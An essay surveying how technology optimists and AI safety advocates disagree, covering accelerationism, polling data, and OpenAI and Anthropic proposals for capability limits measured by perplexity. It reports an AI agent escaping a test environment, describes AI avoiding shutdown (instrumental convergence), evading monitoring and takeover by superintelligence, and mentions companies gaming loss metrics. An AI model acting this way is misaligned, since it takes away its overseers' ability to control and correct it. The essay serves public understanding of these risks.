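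One reader defended a presumption in favor of progress by comparing it to the rule against lying. Lying is sometimes right, but the rule is a reminder to demand strong evidence before making an exception. The reader also thought that many people are too gloomy about new inventions, even though they are happy to use those of the last decade. Another reader argued that since nobody has yet built an AI that matches people at everything, the record of all technology is the only evidence available.

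The presumption that technology is good is sensible for most inventions because it protects useful things from people who dislike anything new. But it is based on how often technology has turned out well, and doesn't account for how bad the exceptions could be. If 99 inventions each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 1,000 units of harm, the presumption is right 99 percent of the time, but the world is still 901 units worse off. Elmore's labels have a similar fault, since she assumes much of what she needs to show when she calls AI a weapon.

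The two sides of that discussion held similar views on policy. One participant said that even if AI had a 90 percent chance of going wonderfully, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be far too high. The defender of the presumption agreed that the risk was too high and supported safety research and careful regulation, but still thought AI might well be the best technology ever. They disagreed about whether to call AI an exception to the rule.

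### One dial for everything

Despite this common ground, thoughtful supporters of progress often dismiss AI risk with arguments they would reject on other subjects. In "The Dial of Progress" (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that they do this because they see politics as controlling a single dial. In their view, every restriction turns the dial down, whatever its merits, and decades of restrictions on housing, energy and medicine have already turned it much too low. Someone who believes this will oppose even a sensible AI rule because they see it as a move against growth in general.

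Opposing even a good AI rule can make sense if the rule would encourage bad rules elsewhere. If it did 10 units of good but encouraged nine bad rules that each did 2 units of harm, the world would be 8 units worse off. Mowshowitz agrees that society restricts progress too much almost everywhere, and he wants fewer restrictions on nearly everything except the most powerful AI. If he is right that people can hold both views and act on them, a good AI rule need not encourage bad rules elsewhere.

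Supporters of progress can point to safety rules that backfired. Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, Scott Alexander's report on the movement's first conference, describes an American standard that requires nuclear plants to be as safe as reasonably achievable. If engineers design a cheaper plant, regulators can reply that the company now has more money to spend on safety, so the saving disappears. Utilities keep burning coal, which is much more dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of noise, and the ban still applied after engineers had designed much quieter aircraft.

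The speakers agreed that governments should regulate for safety and the environment. They concluded from these cases that the rules should set a standard, such as a limit on noise, and leave engineers to find a way to meet it. Most people who worry about AI could accept that approach. It is harder to apply to existential risk, because the chance that an AI will take over is harder to measure than the loudness of a sonic boom.

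### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a partly joking reply to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its founders were the pseudonymous Bayeslord and "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes AI safety as one of e/acc's chief adversaries. But it quotes Bayeslord saying that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and asking people to stop claiming that e/acc opposes work on alignment. The founders object to letting fear guide invention, and think people learn about a technology mainly by using it.

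They also hold a view about values that has little to do with how likely disaster is. In their 2022 statement of principles, they declare no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Someone who takes that seriously may see an AI that replaced humanity as a successor, much as Barnett does, rather than as a catastrophe.

The investor Marc Andreessen supports similar policies for different reasons. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" beside sustainability, tech ethics and degrowth as names for one long campaign against technology. This is the clearest example of treating attitudes to technology as a single dial. The manifesto also says that slowing AI will cost lives, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In an essay a few months earlier, Andreessen had called the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone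 a category error, because AI is a program and not a living thing with motives. That factual claim is weak, because a program doesn't need to be alive to pursue a goal in ways that harm people. The manifesto never says how much delay he would accept if he came to think the danger was real.

### Progress studies

The movement that Cowen and Collison named is less sure about AI. Alexander expected to find accelerationists at the 2024 conference, but most of the people he spoke to were worried about safety and didn't know where AI was heading. Most supported AI anyway, out of what Astral Codex Ten calls "generic loyalty to Progress". Alexander admits to feeling a little of this loyalty himself. His account is based only on the people who happened to talk to him.

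Jason Crawford, who has done much to organize the progress movement, wrote in 2023 that he liked e/acc's ambition but thought it was more a mood than a philosophy. He regards safety as a part of progress, which engineers and good institutions achieve just as they achieve speed or low cost. People want an advanced civilization to keep them from dying in disasters, among other things. On this view, a safer airplane is a better airplane, and it makes no sense to ask whether its designer is for safety or for progress.

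That works well when one design can be both faster and safer, but it gives no guidance when speed and safety conflict, which is the case the safety-first ranking is about. Crawford came closer to addressing that conflict in the discussion of *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel, 2021), which compares the movement with the effective altruists who care most about the long-term future. He accepted that material progress had dangerously outrun moral and social progress, and he liked the idea of developing protective technologies first. But he couldn't tell what a practical program would look like, and he wasn't convinced that slowing down reduces risk, since more knowledge and wealth might reduce it faster.

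### Safety advocates who like technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold one of the most alarming views of AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international agreement to stop its development. Yet their institute said in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely. In 2023, when Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, he was willing to consider an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology and medicine.

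Other advocates want a narrower prohibition but base it on more than the risk of extinction. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) denies that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and sets out a plan to prevent it. The essay argues for building other kinds of AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre wants powerful tools that people direct, and opposes machines meant to replace people. It would trouble him if machines replaced people at work and in government, even if everyone survived.

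### Critics of progress itself

Some critics would object to much of modern technology even if it posed no existential risk. Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025), for example, blames technology and the pursuit of growth for cutting people off from nature, religion and the places they come from.

The anthropologist Jason Hickel objects to growth in total production as a goal, but he would welcome a new vaccine or a better solar panel. His book *Less Is More* (2020) proposes that rich countries use less energy and material while expanding things like health care and renewable power. It is therefore unfair to group him with the opponents of technology, as people often do.

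The table shows what each group would probably want if no technology could cause an existential catastrophe. Few of the groups have said directly what they would want in that case.

| Position | Wants now | Would want without existential risk | How clear this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Faster progress in everything, including AI | The same | Inferred, since its founders already put little weight on the risk |
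| Andreessen | No slowing of AI | The same | Inferred from his denial of the danger |
| Progress studies | Faster growth and better-designed safety rules | Faster growth, with rules for ordinary harms | Mostly clear |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt to superintelligence, but not for ever | Superintelligence | Clear that they want it once it is safe; their preferred speed isn't |
| Advocates of AI as a tool only | Strong AI tools, no AGI | Probably still some limits on replacing people | Largely silent |
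| Hickel | Less material and energy use in rich countries | Much the same, because ecological harm would remain | Inferred |
| Kingsnorth | Resistance to the whole technological system | The same | Inferred |

Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree most about what to do today, but their views would be fairly similar in a safe world. Kingsnorth opposes superintelligence now, as Yudkowsky does, but the two would disagree about it once it became safe.

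### Do worried people oppose technology?

Pollsters seldom ask the same people about AI risk and about technology in general, so the evidence on how those views overlap is indirect. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Yet 66 percent wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines, one of its most ambitious uses, and 74 percent wanted it to help forecast the weather. At least 16 percent of adults must therefore be worried about AI and also want it used to develop medicines. That is about a third of the worried, and the true share is probably much higher. But 73 percent of adults wanted AI to play no part in advising people about their faith. People seem to judge AI by what it is for, much as Elmore recommends.

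Americans also say they would give up some speed. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. A poll of 2,000 adults that fall, for the Future of Life Institute, found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position. The figure also doesn't separate people who would wait, like Yudkowsky, from people who would never allow it, which is the most important distinction here.

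AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but similar shares of both groups worry that the government will regulate it too little. Pew compared 1,013 American AI experts with the public in 2024. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much.

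In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, covering 2,778 who had published at leading conferences. Of these, 68 percent thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of those optimists, about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. About 35 percent of respondents wanted AI to progress more slowly than it was, 38 percent wanted it to progress faster, and the rest were content with the current pace.

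These researchers chose to work on AI, so they are unlikely to dislike technology. But the survey does show that a person can be both optimistic and worried. A smaller study by Severin Field in 2025 points to one reason experts differ. Of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such arguments. This could be because hearing the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people look for them.

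### Limits on AI that its makers propose

AI companies themselves are now enthusiastic about AI and also call for limits on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that because AI should empower people, companies should keep building it and also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

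OpenAI wants rivals to adopt the limits too, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that OpenAI says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair description until somebody fills those gaps.

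The proposal does include a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity describes the result of the first stage:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(average of ln p)

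Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and L is called the loss. A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on such limits and not pass one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

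Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. He wants to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the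 loss look worse without making the model less able. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks helped cause some recent incidents.

Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Landymore reports that Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day pause before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

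Pachocki and Kaplan want much the same thing but disagree about how to measure it. Experiments could help settle that disagreement. Their companies both profit from AI, and according to The New Atlantis, some people suspect that large developers ask for regulation to win favor with governments. That is a reason to insist on outside inspectors, whichever measure the inspectors use.

### Facts and values

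Much of the disagreement between advocates of progress and of safety is also about facts. Cowen is the clearest example. He and the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote against discounting the future, so he can't be putting growth first out of simple impatience. But he once estimated, half joking, that advanced civilization has only about 700 or 800 years left. If he's right, then by Bostrom's arithmetic, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies only about seven years of delay.

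Daniel shows why the same assumption makes growth look so important. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles about 14 times, while one growing at 3 percent doubles about 21 times and ends up more than 100 times as large as the first. The growth rate therefore matters a great deal if civilization ends then, but, as Christiano argued, it hardly matters in the end if civilization lasts for millions of years.

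Supporters of progress also tend to see more danger in stagnation. The investor Peter Thiel told an early effective altruism conference that continued stagnation in the rich world leads to apocalypse, whereas renewed innovation offers at least a chance of avoiding it. Cowen seems to share the worry that a stagnant economy makes politics more dangerous, though he also thinks the world should spend more on reducing existential risk. Historians and economists can gather evidence on whether stagnation leads to war, and although it won't be conclusive, it could change minds.

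Crawford's disagreement is partly about values. Unlike Cowen, he hopes civilization will last for millions or billions of years. But he cares more about people who exist than about people who might, and he dislikes asking the living to suffer for future generations. He calls this an unresolved paradox in his thinking. He says he might weigh the future quite differently if medicine cured aging and he could expect to live to see it.

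The most pressing value dispute in late 2026 is about who should be in charge. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule people permanently and hoped it would be kind. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco, and objects that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own lives. OpenAI accepts part of the worry. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one plan that avoids handing power to AI and isn't at least as bad as doing so: not building superintelligence.

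People who agree about whether humans could keep control of such a system may still disagree about whether losing control to a wise and gentle one would be bad, because that depends on their values. Someone who cares only about how happy people are could call that future safe. Someone who thinks that governing ourselves is a large part of what makes human life worthwhile would consider it a permanent and drastic loss, and so an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. These two people would therefore disagree about what a world without existential risk looks like.
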